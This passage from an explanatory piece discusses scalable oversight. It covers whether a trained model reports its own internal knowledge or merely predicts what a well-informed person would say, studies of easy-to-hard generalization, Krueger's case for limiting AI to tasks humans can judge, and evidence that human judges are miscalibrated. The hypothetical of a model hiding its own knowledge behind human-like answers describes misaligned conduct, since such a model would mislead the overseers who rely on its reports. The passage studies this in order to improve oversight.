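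ARC was looking for ways a training method could fail in the worst case, so its argument shows that human simulation is possible, not that it is likely. A system might instead learn direct translation from easy cases and keep using it on hard ones. There is some evidence that training on easy cases can carry over to hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. For example, training on primary-school science questions helped models answer university-level ones.

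Evidence from later work is less direct. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which questions a strong model could already answer. Trained on one set of science questions, the classifier worked to some extent on other subjects and levels of difficulty. Wen and colleagues trained on easy to medium programming problems and tested on a set that included much harder ones. Their best method also worked on this task, but they do not report its results on the harder problems separately.

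All these tests measure accuracy on questions that the researchers can check. They do not distinguish a system whose answers reflect its own internal information from one that predicts what a well-informed person would say, because both would give the right answers. The two would differ only where people are wrong, and a test whose labels people can verify leaves out those cases.

### Choosing what to build

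How much this matters depends on which systems developers build. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* that developers should make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people "feel they can competently judge", either unaided or with conventional tools. He thinks they should not be trying to build "AI CEOs", whose decisions people could not evaluate. On this view, research on superhuman feedback mostly makes AI more capable.

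Krueger mainly objects that the case for safety becomes circular. Developers would trust a system because an AI assistant helped to check it, but they would first need a reason to trust the assistant. He does see one use for assisted judgement. A system would be released only if people working alone and people with AI help both approved it. The assistant could then block a release but could not cause one that unaided people would have rejected.

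One commenter replied that the danger comes from how capable the models are, not from the jobs people give them. If developers keep building more capable models but train them only on simple tasks, anyone who later fine-tunes one for something more ambitious could cause a catastrophe. The commenter thought it would be better to stop building such models, but that if they exist, people will want trustworthy AI systems that can help with complex work. Krueger answered that the two restrictions are compatible, and that a society worried enough to adopt one would probably adopt the other.

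Krueger's rule also depends on people knowing what they can judge. The freelancers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after 20 minutes of research, so feeling competent is not a reliable sign that someone can judge an answer. To follow the rule, developers would have to measure how often people catch mistakes in each kind of task, using examples with known answers.
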